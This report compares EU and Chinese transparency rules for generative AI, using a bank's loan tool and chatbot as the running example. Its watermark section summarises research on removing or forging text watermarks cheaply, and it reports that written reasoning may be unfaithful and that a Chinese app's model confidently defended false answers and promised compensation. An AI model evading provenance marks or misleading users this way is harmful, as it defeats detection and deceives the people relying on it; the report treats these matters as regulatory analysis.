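# Transparency and auditing requirements for AI decision-making under EU and Chinese generative-AI rules

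## The two sets of rules and what they mean by transparency

The European Union's AI Act and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services both require transparency from companies that offer generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video. The AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across the EU, covers nearly every kind of AI. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover only generative services and are much shorter, with 24 articles.

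Both texts use "transparency" for several duties, and a company can meet one while failing others. Depending on the article, a company may have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, give a regulator a technical file, or answer an inspector's questions about training data. Other laws add a duty to explain a loan refusal to the applicant.

### Language models and a bank that uses one

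Most of these services use a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which fragment is likely to come next. It adds that fragment and repeats the process to build up an answer. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read a lending policy from them, so a developer could hand over every weight and the recipient would still not know why the model turned down a particular applicant.

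Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model generates these steps as text, just as it generates the answer, so they are not a log of its computation. They sometimes describe accurately how the model reached its answer, but the factors they list can differ from those that produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the output.

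Suppose a bank has customers in the EU and mainland China, and has built two tools on a language model that it licenses from a developer and did not train. Loan officers use the first tool to assess applications. They give it an applicant's file, with income, debts and payment history, and it recommends approval or refusal with a few paragraphs of reasons. An officer then makes the decision. The second tool is a public chatbot on the bank's website that answers questions about accounts and mortgages.

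### How the AI Act divides the field

The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and conflating them causes much confusion. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Legislators distinguished the two for legal certainty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. In the example, the developer supplies a general-purpose model, while the loan tool and the chatbot are AI systems.

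The Act's duties for AI systems grow with the risk of the use. It bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are the next tier and carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the closed list in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and border control, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. Chatbots and content generators have lighter duties under Article 50, which concern telling people that AI is involved and marking its output. Most other systems have almost no duties under the Act.

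The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Systemic risks are risks specific to the most capable models that could spread widely through the economy or society. Providers of models with such risks must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

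A party's duties depend on its role. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in professional work. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the bank is both the provider and the deployer of its loan tool. If the bank had bought a finished tool from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank only the deployer. In either case, the developer of the underlying model keeps the duties attached to that model.

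Enforcement is also divided between models and systems, though less neatly. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities in each member state supervise most systems. National enforcement has had a poor start. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) found that as of March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

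The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also gave the office exclusive supervision of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer's own public chatbot, while a national authority supervises the bank's chatbot, which is built on someone else's model. The national financial supervisor would normally oversee the loan tool. This would hold even if the bank had trained its own model, because the amendment has an exception for financial institutions.

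### The dates after the Digital Omnibus, and the fines

The Omnibus also changed the timetable. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
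| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026; new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products of Annex I |

The Annex III duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which would have raised the cost of compliance. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III: the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of their providers and deployers. Other parts of the Act keep their dates, including Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions. However, Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, so its scope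 depends on the postponed rules.

Under a less noticed provision, the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that entered service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. A bank that starts using a loan tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could stay outside the high-risk rules well past December 2027. It is hard to judge how much this exemption matters for language models. Companies often replace the underlying model, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant design change, but the amendment gives no test for deciding whether it is one.

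The Act caps fines at an amount in euros or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, and small and medium-sized firms the lower. The Omnibus extended the lower cap to firms somewhat above that size. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists the cap for banned practices as €35 million or 7 percent. The European Union's *Article 99* (2024) sets it at €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of provider duties, deployer duties and Article 50. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to the same €15 million or 3 percent for intentional or negligent breaches. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus also introduced daily penalty payments to force companies to submit to inspections or hand over information.

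The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect in August 2026. It can fine providers, request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical talks with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks fall short.

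### The Interim Measures and their place in Chinese law

China has no general AI law. It has national statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and beneath them narrower rules for particular technologies. The main rules for generative AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven bodies issued jointly by an order of 10 July 2023. The seven are the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), which is the lead regulator of these services; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the broadcasting regulator; and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and IT, and public security, the last of which runs the police.

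The legal force of a Chinese text depends on its rank. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank just below the constitution. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue on their own authority and which rank below both laws and administrative regulations. Technical standards fill in the detail. Standards with the prefix GB, such as the national standard for labelling AI-generated content, are mandatory. The national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services has the prefix GB/T, which means it is a recommendation and not binding on its own, though a regulator may still use it to assess a service.

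In the translation of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 2 applies the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The rules do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. If a service from abroad reaches mainland users and breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked by technical means.

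"Provider" also has a different meaning in the two sets of rules. Under the Interim Measures, a provider is anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface, whether or not they trained the model. In China, the bank is therefore the provider of its chatbot and has all of a provider's duties. In the EU, the bank is also the chatbot's provider, but the developer is responsible for the duties that concern the model itself.

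Article 4(5), the transparency clause, requires only that providers take "effective measures to increase transparency in generative AI services", according to the type of service, and make generated content more accurate and reliable. The article on definitions explains three terms, but transparency is not one of them. On its own, the clause would be close to unenforceable, since almost any measure could count as effective.

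The practical content of the Chinese transparency requirement comes from other articles. Article 10 requires providers to disclose the users, occasions and purposes a service is meant for. Article 12 requires labels on generated images and video. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC (beian), which adds them to its public list. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain its training data, its rules for tagging that data and how its algorithms work. The state receives the most detailed disclosure, while the public gets a description of the service, a label and a complaints channel. No article gives a person the right to learn why a model produced a particular output.

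The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers instead to the penalties in higher-level statutes. One of these, the Personal Information Protection Law, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. Where the statutes provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, publish criticism or order a correction by a deadline, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension may well hurt a company that depends on a public chatbot for its income more than a fine would.

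### Which rules reach the bank today

In the EU, Article 50 has applied to the chatbot since 2 August 2026. In mainland China, it is a generative service for the public, so the Interim Measures apply in full.

The loan tool, by contrast, falls outside China's Interim Measures as long as only the bank's own staff use it, because the bank is then using generative AI without offering it to the public. The recommendation affects the applicant, but the test under Article 2 is who receives the service.

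The EU classifies the tool as high-risk. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons because, according to *Recital 58* of the Act, they determine people's access to money and essential services. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid it by adding a human to the process, even a loan officer who makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never systems that profile people, and predicting from someone's finances whether they will repay a loan is profiling.

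Loans to companies are outside the category. The draft is less clear about small businesses. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data.

The tool is on the list, but the list's duties do not start until 2 December 2027. Until then, personal-data law mainly governs the tool, alongside the ordinary rules on banking and consumer credit. The relevant data laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Omnibus leaves in force alongside the AI Act, and China's Personal Information Protection Law. Both give people rights when an automated decision seriously affects them, and breaches of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

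Data-protection law constrains the bank, but it was designed for another purpose and focuses on individuals and their data. It requires the bank to assess the risks of its data processing, but not to have the kind of technical file on the system ready for a regulator before first use that the high-risk rules will require. It may also change before the high-risk rules apply. A second EU simplification package, which as proposed would amend the GDPR, was still under negotiation in July 2026, and the law firm Freshfields expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

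The distinction between the two tools holds only while the bank keeps them apart. If the chatbot started telling customers whether they qualify for a loan, it would be evaluating creditworthiness under EU rules, and the European Commission would treat linked components as one system if together they influence the decision. In China, the assessment would reach the public through a generative service, and the bank would find it hard to keep arguing that the tool is internal.

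### Six kinds of transparency

Unlike the Interim Measures, the AI Act describes transparency in its preamble. Recital 27, which the commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes, combines at least four elements with different recipients in one sentence: "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection and research ethics, divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, and adds that traceability makes auditing easier.

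A finer division is more useful for working out what duties a company has and to whom. The last column of the table uses the example of one applicant whom the bank has refused.

| Kind | What it is | Who receives it | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Information that AI is in use and what its limits are | Users and affected people | "An AI system helped assess your application" |
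| Documentation | A written account of how a model or system works in general, and how well | Regulators, and companies that build on or deploy it | The tool's purpose, training data and error rates |
| Explanation | An account of why one decision came out as it did | The person affected | "Your debts are too high for your income" |
| Traceability | Records from which someone can reconstruct how an output came about | The bank's own staff, auditors and regulators | The file, the instructions, the model version, the officer who signed |
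| Audit | A check against stated criteria by someone who did not build the system | Whoever ordered it, often a regulator or the bank's board | A test of whether similar applicants get similar answers |
| Interpretability evidence | Evidence about the model's internal computation | Technical specialists, mostly at the developer or an auditor | Signs that the model inferred the applicant's ethnicity and used it |

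Documentation, records and explanations are easy to confuse. Documentation describes the model in general, so even a flawless technical file may not make it possible to reconstruct what happened to a particular applicant. That requires records of the individual case. These can show exactly what went into the model and what came out without explaining why the input led to that output.

The most harmful confusion is between explanation and interpretability evidence. The applicant needs a reason in plain words that they can contest or act on. The model can write a fluent one in a second, but it may not be faithful to how the model made the decision. The sentence about debts and income can't settle this, since the model could have written the same sentence if the applicant's postcode had been the deciding factor. Evidence from inside the model might help, but would mean nothing to most applicants.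 The AI Act's preamble also covers a different kind of understanding. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, high-risk systems should let deployers understand how they work. A bank could meet much of that requirement with clear instructions and performance figures, without anyone having examined the model's internal computation.

Unlike the other five, an audit ends in a judgement. Auditors draw on documentation and records, can test explanations, and may use interpretability evidence if there is any. An auditor who gets only the notice and the bank's own explanations has little to check them against.

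## Notices to users and labels on generated content

Notice is the easiest kind of transparency to provide, and both the EU and Chinese rules already require it. In the EU, four paragraphs of Article 50 of the AI Act each create a duty. A fifth requires the information to be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings and accessible to people with disabilities, and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or its output.

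| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Build the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The person in the conversation |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or alters audio, images, video or text | Mark the output so that software can recognise it, and supply a means of detection | Anyone who later meets the content |
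| 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell people that the system is operating | Everyone exposed to it |
| 50(4) | Deployer that makes a deepfake or publishes certain AI-written texts | Disclose visibly that AI generated or altered the content | The audience |

The fullest official interpretation of these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. On that date the Commission approved only their content, and according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations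 for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, offers 23 language versions and describes the guidelines as adopted.

All four duties have an exception for systems that the law allows for fighting crime. The paragraph 1 exception does not cover services the public uses to report crimes, so a bank's AI hotline for fraud reports must still identify itself as AI.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

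Paragraph 1 covers systems meant for direct, two-way exchange with people. The bank's chatbot clearly fits this description, but the loan tool does not, at least for applicants, who don't interact with it. The European Commission excludes decision-support systems whose users only see an output, and AI that helps customer service staff write their own replies. But a bank can't avoid the duty to disclose just by giving an employee the power to step in. If the chatbot writes some replies and a person writes others, the bank must disclose which ones come from the AI, except for AI replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

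Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient notice on its own. Neither is a banner such as "Services on this website use AI", the bare word "assistant", or a statement that the system uses LLMs, which means little to most customers. A hidden watermark doesn't count as notice either, because people in the conversation can't see it.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will probably be enough in most cases. The European Commission expects periodic reminders where users are more vulnerable or stand to lose more if misled, and its examples include financial advice, insurance and complaints handling. Explaining mortgages is close enough to financial advice that a bank would be unwise to rely on a single notice in a chatbot that does this. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a customer asks or seems to think a person is replying.

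AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Providers often can't know in advance whom an agent will meet, so under the guidelines, they should design it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

A provider doesn't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI system if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the person is dealing with AI, and a provider can't rely on the exception if the general public, including children or people with cognitive disabilities, can use the system. Coding assistants for professional developers qualify, as do internal tools for trained staff, which would include the bank's loan officers.

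The guidelines' narrow exception to the notice requirement is stricter than the Act's wording seems to require, since the statutory test concerns an average person. One argument for strictness is that a notice costs almost nothing and people find it increasingly hard to recognise a machine by its writing or voice. However, people stop reading notices that appear everywhere. The guidelines acknowledge this "banner blindness" and recommend proportionate notices, but the narrow exception will lead to more of them.

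### Marking content so that software can recognise it

Paragraph 2 protects people who come across the content later, perhaps on another website, without having used the system. The provider must both mark the output in a form that software can read and give these people a way to check for the mark.

As far as is feasible given its cost and the state of the art, the technical solution must be effective (work in practice), reliable (identify content accurately under normal conditions), robust (still identify it accurately after common alterations and deliberate attacks), and interoperable (work across different providers' systems).

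Light editing is exempt from marking. The European Commission counts grammar correction, noise reduction and AI translation as light editing. It does not count summaries, or photo edits that change the meaning by removing a person. The line between translation and summary is drawn for convenience rather than on principle, since a bad translation can distort a text more than a good summary does. Computer code, very short outputs such as single words, and a model's intermediate reasoning steps also need no mark.

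There is also a narrow exemption for internal business content. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisations concerned may see it, and the company must not intend to share it externally. The loan tool meets the condition about readers as long as only the bank's staff see its reasons. It probably fails the technical condition, because the Commission's examples are engineering designs, maintenance output and internal documentation processes, and a few paragraphs on why a named person should not get a mortgage do not fit easily among them. The bank would therefore be safer marking the text.

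The bank does not have to build the marking itself. Article 50 does not cover general-purpose models themselves, but the Commission encourages their developers to mark output at the model level, and companies that build on a model can use those marks. The bank remains responsible for the result, so it would have to ask the developer whether the licensed model marks its text, then check that the marks survive processing by the bank's own software.

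### Emotion recognition, deepfakes and published text

Paragraph 3 applies to deployers that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories such as age groups. They must tell everyone exposed that the system is operating, for instance with a sign at each entrance to a room. The AI Act doesn't require them to explain why they use it, though data-protection law may. For example, a bank that analysed callers' voices for signs of distress would have to tell the callers. It generally couldn't analyse its employees' voices this way, because the Act largely bans emotion recognition at work.

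Paragraph 4 requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the definition also covers realistic depictions of invented people. For example, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees is a deepfake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not.

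Reading "existing" to mean "realistic" is generous, but it fits the purpose of the rule, because an invented eyewitness can mislead people as well as an impersonated one. A company facing a fine could still plausibly argue that legislators would have written "realistic" if they had meant it.

The label must be visible or audible without any special tool, so the provider's hidden mark does not satisfy the deployer's duty. Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, for example in the credits. People acting purely privately, such as someone who posts a deepfake on social media for fun, do not have to label content under paragraph 4, but the company behind the tool must still mark the file.

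The paragraph also covers text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The guidelines define such matters broadly enough to include a listed company's report to investors. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must address the substance and include fact-checking, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off.

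Most companies will probably prefer the exemption to the label. The law firm DLA Piper, in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), expects the exemption to help mainly organisations that can document a real editorial process. If regulators require that documentation, a label on a text will tend to mean that nobody has taken responsibility for checking it, which is more useful to a reader than knowing that AI was involved.

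### The deadline of 2 December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 to every system in use, whatever its launch date, with one temporary exception. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection requirements in paragraph 2. If the bank launched its chatbot in spring 2026, it had to show the notice by 2 August and mark the chatbot's text by 2 December.

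Providers do not have to mark content from before August. But a company must label text on matters of public interest if it publishes the text after that date, even if it generated the text earlier. Under the guidelines, the exemption for high-risk systems already in service does not extend to Article 50, so a bank with an old loan tool must still meet any Article 50 duties that apply to it.

### The Code of Practice

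Article 50 prescribes no marking technique. The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, provides more detail. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 of the article. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the section for deployers.

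Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show but doesn't guarantee it. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, another law firm's commentary, notes that signing creates no presumption of conformity and that regulators can still find violations by companies that follow the Code. Companies that don't sign should expect more questions. The Commission wants them to compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, which will probably make the Code the practical standard for everyone.

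Providers that sign must generally mark content with at least signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no current technique meets all four legal requirements alone. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so the watermark is enough there. Providers must also offer a detection tool, generally free of charge. When their systems transform someone else's content, they must keep existing metadata marks where feasible. They must also prohibit users from removing marks.

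The Code gives deployers a free icon with the letters "AI", which they can replace with an equivalent label. On video, the icon or label must appear at the start, at regular intervals and after interruptions, so that viewers who join late also see it. Audio-only content must begin with a spoken disclaimer.

### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. To sign it, the provider's software records that AI generated the content and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software then signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

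IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the Code's description, although the Code doesn't name it. C2PA is an open standard for signed records of where content came from. These records are easy to lose because a screenshot is a new file with none of the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata when users upload an image.

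A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it can be a pattern of pixel changes too small for a person to see but which a detector can find. The Code requires markings to withstand ordinary processing such as mirroring, a change of file format or a screenshot. Google uses both layers, C2PA metadata and its own watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies Google works with on these two layers.

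With fingerprinting, the provider stores a compact numerical summary of each output and later compares suspicious content against the stored summaries. With logging, it keeps a record of what the system generated. Neither method puts anything in the content, so there is nothing to strip out, but both require a large database about what users have made, which only the provider can search. The Code allows both methods only as supplements.

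Detection is still fragmented, so a fact-checker with an unlabelled image may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories to the Code must adopt a common solution for watermarks by 2 February 2027. IPTC quotes two routes from the Code: a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector, or a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

### How to test a text for a watermark

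A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), the software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into two lists. It then makes the tokens on one list, the favoured list, slightly more likely to be picked. The split changes at every step, so a reader doesn't notice the pattern. A detector with the key can rebuild each list and count how many tokens in a text came from the favoured one.

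Suppose the favoured list always holds half the vocabulary and the text has 200 tokens. Someone who knows nothing of the key will hit the list about half the time, so the detector expects 100 favoured tokens. Chance moves the count up or down, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations is

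z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 tries. This is strong evidence when the test is run on one suspicious document, but a platform that ran it on ten million human-written texts would wrongly flag more than a hundred. The calculation also assumes that each token is independent of the others, so a detector has to discount repeated phrases.

Watermarks are much harder to detect in short text. If the share of favoured tokens stays at 65 percent, z equals 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. A reply of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least as high. The Code therefore has looser reliability requirements for short text, though commentators disagree on the threshold. Gleiss Lutz give it as 200 tokens, while PLMJ's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives 200 characters, which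 is only about 50 tokens in English. The difference matters for a bank's chatbot, whose typical answer may well fall between the two.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because each list depends on the token before it. Suppose someone replaces 60 of the 200 tokens, with no two next to each other. Each replacement also spoils the test for the following token, so 120 tokens now match the favoured list only by chance and contribute about 60 hits. The other 80 contribute 52. The total of 112 gives a z of only 1.7, which is weak evidence. At that rate, the detector would need about 1,250 tokens to reach 4.2 again.

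In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues had people and other language models rewrite watermarked text. After people had heavily paraphrased the text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. A long report may therefore still be identifiable after a rewrite, but a short customer message won't be.

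Deliberate attacks on watermarks do more damage. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried watermarked models to approximate their hidden watermarking rules. For less than $50, they could remove or forge a watermark with an average success rate above 80 percent. Forgery may worry regulators more, because someone could write a defamatory text that a company's detector would attribute to that company's model.

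Watermarks are nevertheless practical for ordinary use. Dathathri and colleagues, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), tested SynthID's text version on nearly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini and found no loss of quality. But the method needs some freedom in word choice, so an answer with only one right figure, such as today's interest rate, leaves hardly any room for a mark. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own computers can also leave the watermark out.

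The unreliability of watermarks in short text also creates a tension between the Commission's documents. The guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people exposed to the content, but the Code, as DLA Piper explains, lets providers restrict the detector for less reliable text watermarks to verified experts. The restriction is sensible, since an untrained user could take a weak score for proof, but it may leave a customer unable to check a short, suspicious message.

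### Labels in China

China requires visible labels on much more content than the EU does. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to describe their service and guide users towards a sound understanding of the technology. Article 12 requires labels that follow older rules for "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for synthetic media. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces the system from a 2019 regulation on online audio and video through later instruments, each with broader coverage and stricter technical requirements.

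The current rules are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as the Labelling Measures. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* reports that four bodies issued them together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both have applied since 1 September 2025.

AI-generated content needs an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit one in the file's metadata. The explicit label on text can appear at the beginning, middle or end, or in the surrounding interface. On an image, the standard requires the label's characters to be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shortest side. For audio, a provider may use "AI" in Morse code as the label. The implicit label states that AI made the content and includes the provider's name or code and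 a reference number.

The Chinese rules also require platforms that distribute content to check uploaded files for the implicit label and tell users if they find one. If there is no such label but the uploader declares that AI was involved, the platform must mark the content as possibly generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being generated. The AI Act has no equivalent duty, and the European Commission only encourages platforms that pass content on to preserve its marks. The Chinese system is better designed in this respect because most people encounter synthetic content on a platform rather than in the tool that made it.

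China's hidden label is weaker, however, because the Measures require only metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve, and merely encourage watermarks. A provider may also give a user a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced enforcement action under these rules over three products of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies them as the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the generation platform Jimeng AI (or Dreamina) and Maoxiang (or Catbox), an app for chatting with invented characters. Reuters reported that authorities had summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised those responsible, without giving details. According to *China penalizes AI platforms over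 failure to label AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026), the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules.

Without more detail, it is hard to tell how much the sanctions hurt or which kind of missing label led to them. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that regulators there mainly check that non-compliance stays within a tolerable range, and that they rely on recurring campaigns to deter violations. The ByteDance case is consistent with that argument, but a single case can't confirm it.

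Newer rules deal with AI that behaves like a person. China's measures on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required a prominent notice that the user was dealing with AI, further reminders for users who showed signs of dependence, and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The premise is that people who know a companion is artificial can still lose sight of it during a long conversation. The EU guidelines also call for periodic reminders from AI companions.

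### The Hangzhou case

The EU and China both require notices, but people often find out whether a notice is good enough only when something goes wrong. China's Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, ruled on such a case in a judgment made public in January 2026. The case concerned a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI app about applying to a university and received wrong information about its campus. When Liang objected, the app generated replies maintaining that the information was correct, promising to pay 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and suggesting that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Its replies acknowledged the mistake only after Liang supplied the university's official admissions information. Liang then sued the company behind the app for 9,999 yuan.

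The court had to decide whether the promise of compensation bound the company, which standard of liability applied, and whether the company had met that standard. It held that an AI system has no legal personality and can't make a binding declaration, either for itself or as the company's agent. Nothing showed that the company had wanted to be bound by what the model generated.

The court treated the app as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The court reasoned that providers have limited control over individual answers, that wrong information of this sort is not usually very dangerous, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

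It then divided a provider's duty of care into three parts. A provider must strictly review content for the toxic, harmful or illegal material that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. It must also take the technical measures usual in the industry to make answers more accurate, but it has no general duty to ensure that every answer is true.

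The company won, and neither side appealed. It had displayed warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval, in which the model looks up documents before answering. It had also completed its filing with the state, which the court counted as evidence of care. Liang had not proved an actual loss or shown that the false information had changed a decision.

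The duty to warn goes further than Article 50(1), which requires a provider to disclose that a system is AI but not that it makes mistakes. Liang knew from the start that the app was AI, so an EU-style notice would have added nothing. The Chinese warnings may not have helped much either. They were general and appeared alongside correct and false answers alike, while the model's replies defended this answer in increasingly confident terms. The court's test requires an immediate warning where important interests are at stake, and a university application could arguably have met it. A question about whether to take on a mortgage has a stronger case for meeting it. Other Chinese courts need not follow the judgment, but a bank that wanted to rely on it would be wise to put a specific warning next to answers about mortgages.

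### What the refused applicant learns

If the loan tool drafts a refusal letter and the officer reviews and sends it, Article 50(1) requires no notice, because a person has checked the text and is communicating with the applicant. The letter also needs no label under Article 50(4), because it is private and not a publication. The wording may contain a watermark, but the applicant would have to suspect that it was there and find a detector, and the letter may be too short to test.

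From December 2027, the high-risk rules will fill part of this gap. Article 26(11) will require the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in making decisions about them. The notice will be the same for every applicant, whatever the bank decides and whether the tool based its recommendation on their debts or their postcode.

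## Documents about the model and its training data

When a bank builds a lending tool on another company's AI model, the AI Act requires the developer to document the model and the bank to document the tool. Regulators are the main readers of both sets of documents, and the Act gives loan applicants no right to read the bank's technical file. That file will be far longer than the notice applicants will receive from December 2027, which can be a single sentence.

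### What the developer writes about the model

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that Article 53 of the Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models released before these duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

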